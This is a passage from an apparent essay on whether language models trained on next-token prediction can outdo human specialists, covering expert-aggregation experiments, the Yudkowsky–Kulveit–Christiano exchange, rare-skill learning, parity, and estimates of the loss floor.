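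For skill denoising, every expert wrote about everything, and each made independent mistakes. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right, the trained GPT-2 model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. As with the chess moves, the experts' wrong answers differ from one another, so the true answer is usually the most common. At temperature 1, the model was right about as often as a single expert.

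This fails if the experts share a misconception. Skill selection can then help, provided that people write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues show that for a model to outdo two experts, a and b, this average over the test questions has to be positive:

average of (score of a − score of b) × (share written by a − share written by b) > 0

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions correctly, a cryptographer does the reverse, and each writes 80% of the text on their own subject and 20% on the other's. A model that samples from their answers in those proportions is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time on both subjects. Either expert alone averages 50% across the two subjects. If each expert wrote half the text on each subject, the model would also average 50%.

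To test this, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave the experts different specialities. An expert wrote down each fact with probability

α × s + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy on that cluster and α measures how closely experts stick to what they know. With α at 1, an expert who knows nothing about a topic never writes about it. With α at 0.8, the same expert still writes down a fifth of the facts on that topic, all wrongly. With enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. It did better the closer α was to 1.

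Skill generalization concerns questions that no single expert can answer. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither can say who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. They then tested it on two-step questions that needed facts from two experts, without letting it write down the middle step.

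The model answered 34% correctly, against 20% for a shortcut that names the most common answer of the right type. Training on more two-step examples steadily improved the score, but the supply was limited because each expert knew so little. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model name the middle step, here Galadron Abyss, raised it to over 60%.

The researchers suggest why a network might learn to join facts. Memorizing the 80,000 two-step answers takes a table with 80,000 entries. A table of the 54,500 single facts, plus a rule for using it twice, gives those answers and the unseen ones. If training favours the simpler solution, the network should learn the rule. The model knew nearly all of the single facts and still failed on most of the unseen questions, so it had learned the rule only in part, if at all.

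Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which they don't define. The name suggests finding something that none of the experts knew and that nobody could work out by combining what they knew. That is the possibility closest to depth, and these experiments don't test it.

### Joining what two specialists know

Joining two specialists' facts tests breadth, even though neither specialist could answer the question alone, because a specialist with a library has access to the other's knowledge. Anyone who had the experts' paragraphs about Glimmerhold and Galadron Abyss could answer in a minute. The higher score with a written middle step supports this, because the step turns one question that no expert can answer into two that some expert can. The researchers say that this reduces generalization to selection.

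In real research the difficult part is often noticing which facts belong together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read one set of papers reporting that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb and white in the cold, tend to have thick blood, and another reporting that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and neither had connected the findings. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help with Raynaud's, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. He made the connection by reading published papers, so predicting his suggestion would need only breadth.

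The distinction between breadth and depth becomes less clear as the search gets longer. Abreu and colleagues' small world already contains about 1.5 billion pairs of facts, and real science contains far more. A person can narrow these down by looking for papers that share a topic, as Swanson did. But if an answer depends on ten facts from ten fields, and nothing suggests the steps between them, a team could search for a lifetime and miss it. Predicting that answer would require depth even though every fact is in a library. Hard proofs are similar, since each step may be easy to check once someone has found it. So joining facts counts as breadth when a specialist with enough time could find the connection, and as depth when no specialist could.

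### Checks for a sceptic

Someone who doubts that a model's predictions show depth can look for simpler explanations. Memory is the easiest to rule out. As with the medical cases, researchers can compare the model's scores on material from before and after its knowledge cutoff, or use an invented world like the one with Glimmerhold. But these checks can't distinguish depth from breadth. A model trained on every cardiology journal will do well on next month's heart trials without any insight that cardiologists lack.

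The human side should therefore include the best specialist in the field, and how the researchers choose that person matters. Suppose 50 people of equal skill each answer 45 yes-or-no questions and have a 60% chance of being right on each. The best of them will typically get about 76% by luck alone. Researchers can avoid making people look too good by picking the top scorer after the test, or too weak by using the average, if they choose the specialist on one set of questions and compare that person with the model on another.

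Comparing the model with a pooled panel tests whether its lead comes from averaging. Suppose two specialists assign probabilities of 10% and 60% to the outcome that occurs. Their losses are 3.32 and 0.74 bits, an average of 2.03. The mean of their probabilities is 35%, which gives a loss of 1.51 bits. A pool's loss can never exceed the average loss of its members, so a model that beats individuals by half a bit may only be averaging their views. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* cites a test in which a pool of 50 people predicted 28% of the words in a podcast and GPT-2 predicted 36%. Simple averaging across people evidently didn't close that gap. But a pool of people who have never heard of Tupelo won't predict it either, so the panel should include someone from every field the text touches, much as Kulveit imagined for all of humanity.

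People also need more time than the roughly half a minute per token that Redwood's most persistent players averaged, and ideally they should be tested with several time limits. Suppose specialists' loss on a set of results is 3.0 bits after an hour with each paper, 2.7 after two hours and 2.4 after four, while the model's is 1.8. If each doubling of time keeps cutting their loss by 0.3 bits, they will match the model at 16 hours, and its advantage was speed. If their loss instead stops falling at 2.4 bits, even with the library and one another's help, the remaining gap of 0.6 bits is the best evidence of depth that we can get by comparing the model with people.

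## Whether a model learns what the loss rewards

A model that stayed ahead of the best specialists, however long they worked, would have learned something they had not. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky and Kulveit argued about the separate question of whether predicting text tends to produce such models.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Kulveit

Kulveit agreed that human ability is not the upper limit for the task of predicting the internet's text. He objected to Yudkowsky's argument for this, especially the claim that the training task is harder than being an actual human. A brain also predicts what its senses will register next, and human ability is not the upper limit for that task either. For example, a friend of Kulveit's had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson. That required the friend's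 brain to model what huge numbers of particle collisions look like after a complex array of detectors and computers has processed them.

Kulveit therefore called the comparison a "type error", meaning that the two things have no common scale. Tasks can be compared only at a stated level of performance. Predicting the signals in a retina well enough to live as a typical person is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly. But at GPT-4's own level of performance, people fail at GPT-4's task and GPT-4 fails at theirs. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, but that is very little evidence about which is more capable.

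He also argued that a loss function reveals little about what a system will learn. People would gain a great deal from predicting winning lottery numbers, and some try, but nobody can infer human abilities from those facts. A system with limited resources has to divide them among many predictions, and the result depends on its architecture and data.

Yudkowsky replied that he had only been answering the claim that imitating human text limits a model to human ability. He meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve the training task, not that the task is harder than anything a brain could be said to attempt. Kulveit agreed that being human is not enough, but still thought parts of the argument were invalid.

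Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing the minimum of the loss from its slope. Kulveit had discussed the minimum, which real systems may never reach, while the examples concern whether a model about as capable as a person could still lower its loss by becoming more capable. A different commenter read the disputed sentence as saying that the training task is harder than matching human performance on it, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. The commenter noted that this is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi.

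Yudkowsky's argument against the cap succeeds, but Kulveit never defended the cap. Yudkowsky's sentence about being human is true only on a much less striking reading, and Kulveit is right that rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that a model learns it. A later reviewer spotted the same gap in the post's title, which describes trained models, although the argument covers only the task they are trained on.

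### Christiano on imitation

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that models would probably think in ways very unlike people and would become much smarter than people in the limit. But he thought that people who talk about "imitation" mean next-token predictors more than half the time, though he wasn't sure of the figure. GPT is an imitator by definition under that usage, so Yudkowsky rejects in his title a label that many people use for this kind of training.

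Christiano was more interested in where a model's useful thinking comes from. Suppose someone asks a model for the outcome of a news story, then asks it to write out how a person would reason about it. If the written reasoning gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take. If the direct answer is better, the model has learned something that its human-like reasoning leaves out. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. A perfect predictor would gain almost nothing from copying human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world long before any model came close to perfect prediction.

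This matters for depth because a model that learns by copying steps starts from methods people already have. It can apply them faster and in more fields, and may combine them in new ways, but it is less likely to find a connection that no specialist can follow.

He also questioned whether the difficulty of a task means much when a player can do it badly. Suppose you play rock paper scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in one sense is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive, since random play does as well. Similarly, a model can predict text fairly well without doing any of the hardest things that perfect prediction requires.

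### Rare tokens and cheaper gains

Some invented numbers show how weak the reward for a rare ability can be. Suppose that one token in a million calls for a superhuman ability, and that having the ability saves 5 bits on that token. The average loss falls by

5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005 bits per token.

Now suppose that one token in 25 is a comma, and that a slightly better sense of where people put commas lowers the loss on each comma by 0.001 bits. The average loss then falls by 0.00004 bits, eight times as much. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a related point with a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi. People who test a model want to know whether it can name the country, but the loss gives the word "rainy" the same weight as the country's name.

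A rare token can still appear many times in training. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a token that occurs once in a million provides 15 million examples. Whether a model learns from them depends partly on what else it has to learn with the same parameters.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a simple account of this competition, the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. It treats prediction as a collection of separate skills. An idealized learner ranks the skills that its data allow it to learn by how often they are useful, and learns them in that order until it runs out of parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the remaining loss as roughly

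loss ≈ sum of pᵢ over every skill i not yet learned,

where pᵢ is how often the text uses skill i. If pᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i^α, the loss left after n skills shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(α−1), according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). With α at 1.5, halving the remaining loss takes four times as many skills.

In this account, the average loss falls smoothly even if the model acquires each skill suddenly, because each skill affects it so little. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study that found such jumps by calculating the loss separately for different groups of examples. More passes over the same text may not help the model learn the rarest skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that to learn a skill, a model needs a minimum amount of distinct text that uses it, and repeating text doesn't add to that amount.

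The account is probably too pessimistic about abilities that share parts with common ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, although real skills build on one another. A model that has learned arithmetic and chemistry from common text may need to learn only a little more to predict a rare kind of laboratory result.

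Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the competition experimentally in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026). They trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. One task was to compare two tokens by their positions in a secret ranking of 100 random tokens. The other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At the lowest frequency, the model saw one example every ten batches, or about one per 40 million tokens.

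The larger models learned rare tasks much better than the smaller ones. They also did better on pairs left out of training, so they had learned more than the individual examples. Models learned less from 100 examples once every 100 batches than from one example in every batch, although the total was the same.

A simpler experiment with 32 regression tasks suggests why. A narrow network would pick up a little of a rare task and then lose it before the next examples arrived, because the updates for common tasks overwrote it. A wider network had room to keep what it had learned. In this experiment, a feature's priority in the competition was

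utility = how often the task appears × how much of the task the feature explains.

If a task makes up 1% of the data and one feature explains all of it, that feature has a utility of 0.01. If the task needs 100 equally important features, each has a utility of 0.0001. Complex tasks are therefore at a disadvantage, as rare ones are, and judging a chess position as an engine would is both complex and rare in ordinary text.

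These results explain how a model can fail to learn something easy because it is rare. They can't show whether a much larger model would learn something that is both rare and superhuman, since the invented tasks were simple and the largest model was small by current standards. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a bigger model.

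### Parity and other problems without a slope

Gradient descent can fail to learn some tasks even when examples are plentiful. The standard case is parity. Suppose each example is a string of 50 random bits followed by an answer, which is 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn from the examples which positions count. If ten positions count and the network has learned only nine, it is still right only half the time, because the tenth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and flips the answer when it is 1. The network's loss on the answer stays at one bit until it has learned all ten.

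Researchers conjecture that when k of d positions are relevant, the number of training steps certain standard networks need grows at least as fast as d^(k−1). *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that proofs of this exist under specific assumptions. If 10 of 50 positions are relevant, d^(k−1) is 50⁹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵.

An ordinary program can find the positions almost instantly. Each example gives an equation with 50 unknowns, one for whether each position counts, and about sixty random examples are nearly always enough to solve for all of them. Gradient descent instead adjusts the network using averages over many examples, and a partly correct set of positions is uncorrelated with the answer. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) explains that parity remains hard for "statistical query" algorithms, which use only such averages, unless very few positions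 count or nearly all of them do. This is a reason to doubt that a transformer could learn the task from strings and answers alone.

Inverting a hash is also all or nothing, but no known program can do it. Parity is a better example of how a network may fail to learn what the loss rewards, because a laptop can compute parity.

Parity also weakens the commenter's defence of Yudkowsky. A more capable predictor would have a lower loss, but there may be no small change to the current network that makes it more capable. The defence works better for the motion of Mars or the value of a chess position, where partial understanding improves prediction.

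Written steps can make parity learnable. If the text gives the running answer after each relevant position, each new step depends only on the previous answer and the next relevant bit. In one setting in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, where half the positions were relevant, a four-layer transformer trained on such steps got every test answer right. Reinforcement learning can't always replace the missing steps. On a long chain of parity problems, a model has almost no chance of producing a completely correct answer, so it almost never earns a reward to learn from. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* addresses this by revealing part of the answer and letting the model work out the rest.

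### How far the loss can still fall

If current models were already at the loss floor, the loss would have nothing left to reward. Researchers estimate the floor by training models of different sizes and fitting a curve to their losses, typically

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. For language, Finzi and colleagues use a well-known estimate from 2022 that puts E at 1.69 in natural-logarithm units, or about 2.4 bits per token.

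Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give a newer estimate in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. For web text collected in August 2026, they put the floor at 0.46 bits per byte (a byte is about one letter of English), with a range from 0.38 to 0.48. The top of the range is the loss of the best model they measured. That model could lower its loss by only another 5% by the central estimate, or by anywhere from 0 to 22% across the range.

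Even 5% could include the savings from many rare abilities. At 4.5 characters per token, it is about 0.11 bits per token, roughly the combined savings of 20,000 abilities like the invented one, which saves 0.000005 bits.

The estimate also depends on the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the losses of six models and finds that leaving out E changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) obtains a substantial floor with the formula above and a floor near zero with another. It argues for the floor near zero on the grounds that, with a long enough context, almost every passage in a finite collection is unique, so its next token is certain. But a lookup table could memorize such a collection, reach zero loss on it, and still be useless on a new program, so thought experiments about ability need the floor for new text.

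That floor depends on how much text the predictor can see. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of the context length. An estimate from short passages may therefore include uncertainty about facts that the text stated fifty pages earlier.

Using these fits to judge how much superhuman ability the loss could reward has a more basic problem. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that scaling can't bring a model's loss below the true uncertainty of the text. But a fitted curve can't separate that uncertainty from losses that no model has begun to reduce. For example, every current model loses 94 bits on twenty random letters that follow their hash. A fit counts those bits as part of E, although the hash determines the letters. It would also count the loss from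 any other ability that all the models lack.

Models also share many of their failures. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined the predictions of models that differed only in the random choices made during training. They estimate that combining many such models would remove between 5% and 15% of the gap between one model's loss and the best model's loss. The rest of the gap comes from errors the models share, which a luckier training run would not fix.

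### Abilities that don't show in ordinary output

Even if a model learned a superhuman ability, its users might not notice. A model that could predict the results of experiments would still complete an ordinary scientist's grant application with the experiment that scientist would have chosen. Telling the model that the applicant is a genius may not help, just as asking a chess model to play at a very high rating doesn't guarantee better moves.

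The way people sample from a model can hide an ability too. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that common settings cut off the least likely tokens, including some that are correct. Suppose specialists give the true cause of an illness a probability of 0.1% and a model gives it 4%. The model's loss on that answer is 4.6 bits, while the specialists' is 10.0. But if the program samples only from the most likely answers that together make up 90% of the probability, it may never print the true cause.

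Researchers can avoid both problems by reading the probability the model assigns to the real outcome instead of asking it to write. Christiano's distinction suggests testing the model with and without written reasoning. If it predicts better without written reasoning, a reader who sees only its explanations will underestimate the model's ability.

Researchers can also look inside the network. Huang and colleagues found that the first layer's internal state represented their secret ranking of 100 tokens along a single direction, and confirmed that this direction affected the answers. Models that represented the ranking more clearly also did better on new pairs. But Huang and colleagues knew what to look for because they had invented the ranking. If a model had learned a warning sign of disease that no doctor knows, nobody would know which pattern to search for.

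Brief further training can also bring out an ability. In the parity experiments in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, the reward for a correct final answer didn't show the networks how to write out the steps, so they had probably learned this from the few full examples in their earlier training. To check whether further training reveals an ability or teaches it, researchers can give the same training to a second model whose original training text left out the relevant material. If only the first model improves, the ability came from the original text.

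Huang and colleagues' method could also directly test whether models learn to predict text that people can't. Researchers could mix entries from seven-piece chess endgame tables into ordinary text at several known rates, train models of different sizes on each mixture, and measure their loss on positions left out of training. Comparing that loss with that of grandmasters working without a computer would show how common such text has to be before a model of a given size learns to predict it better than they can.
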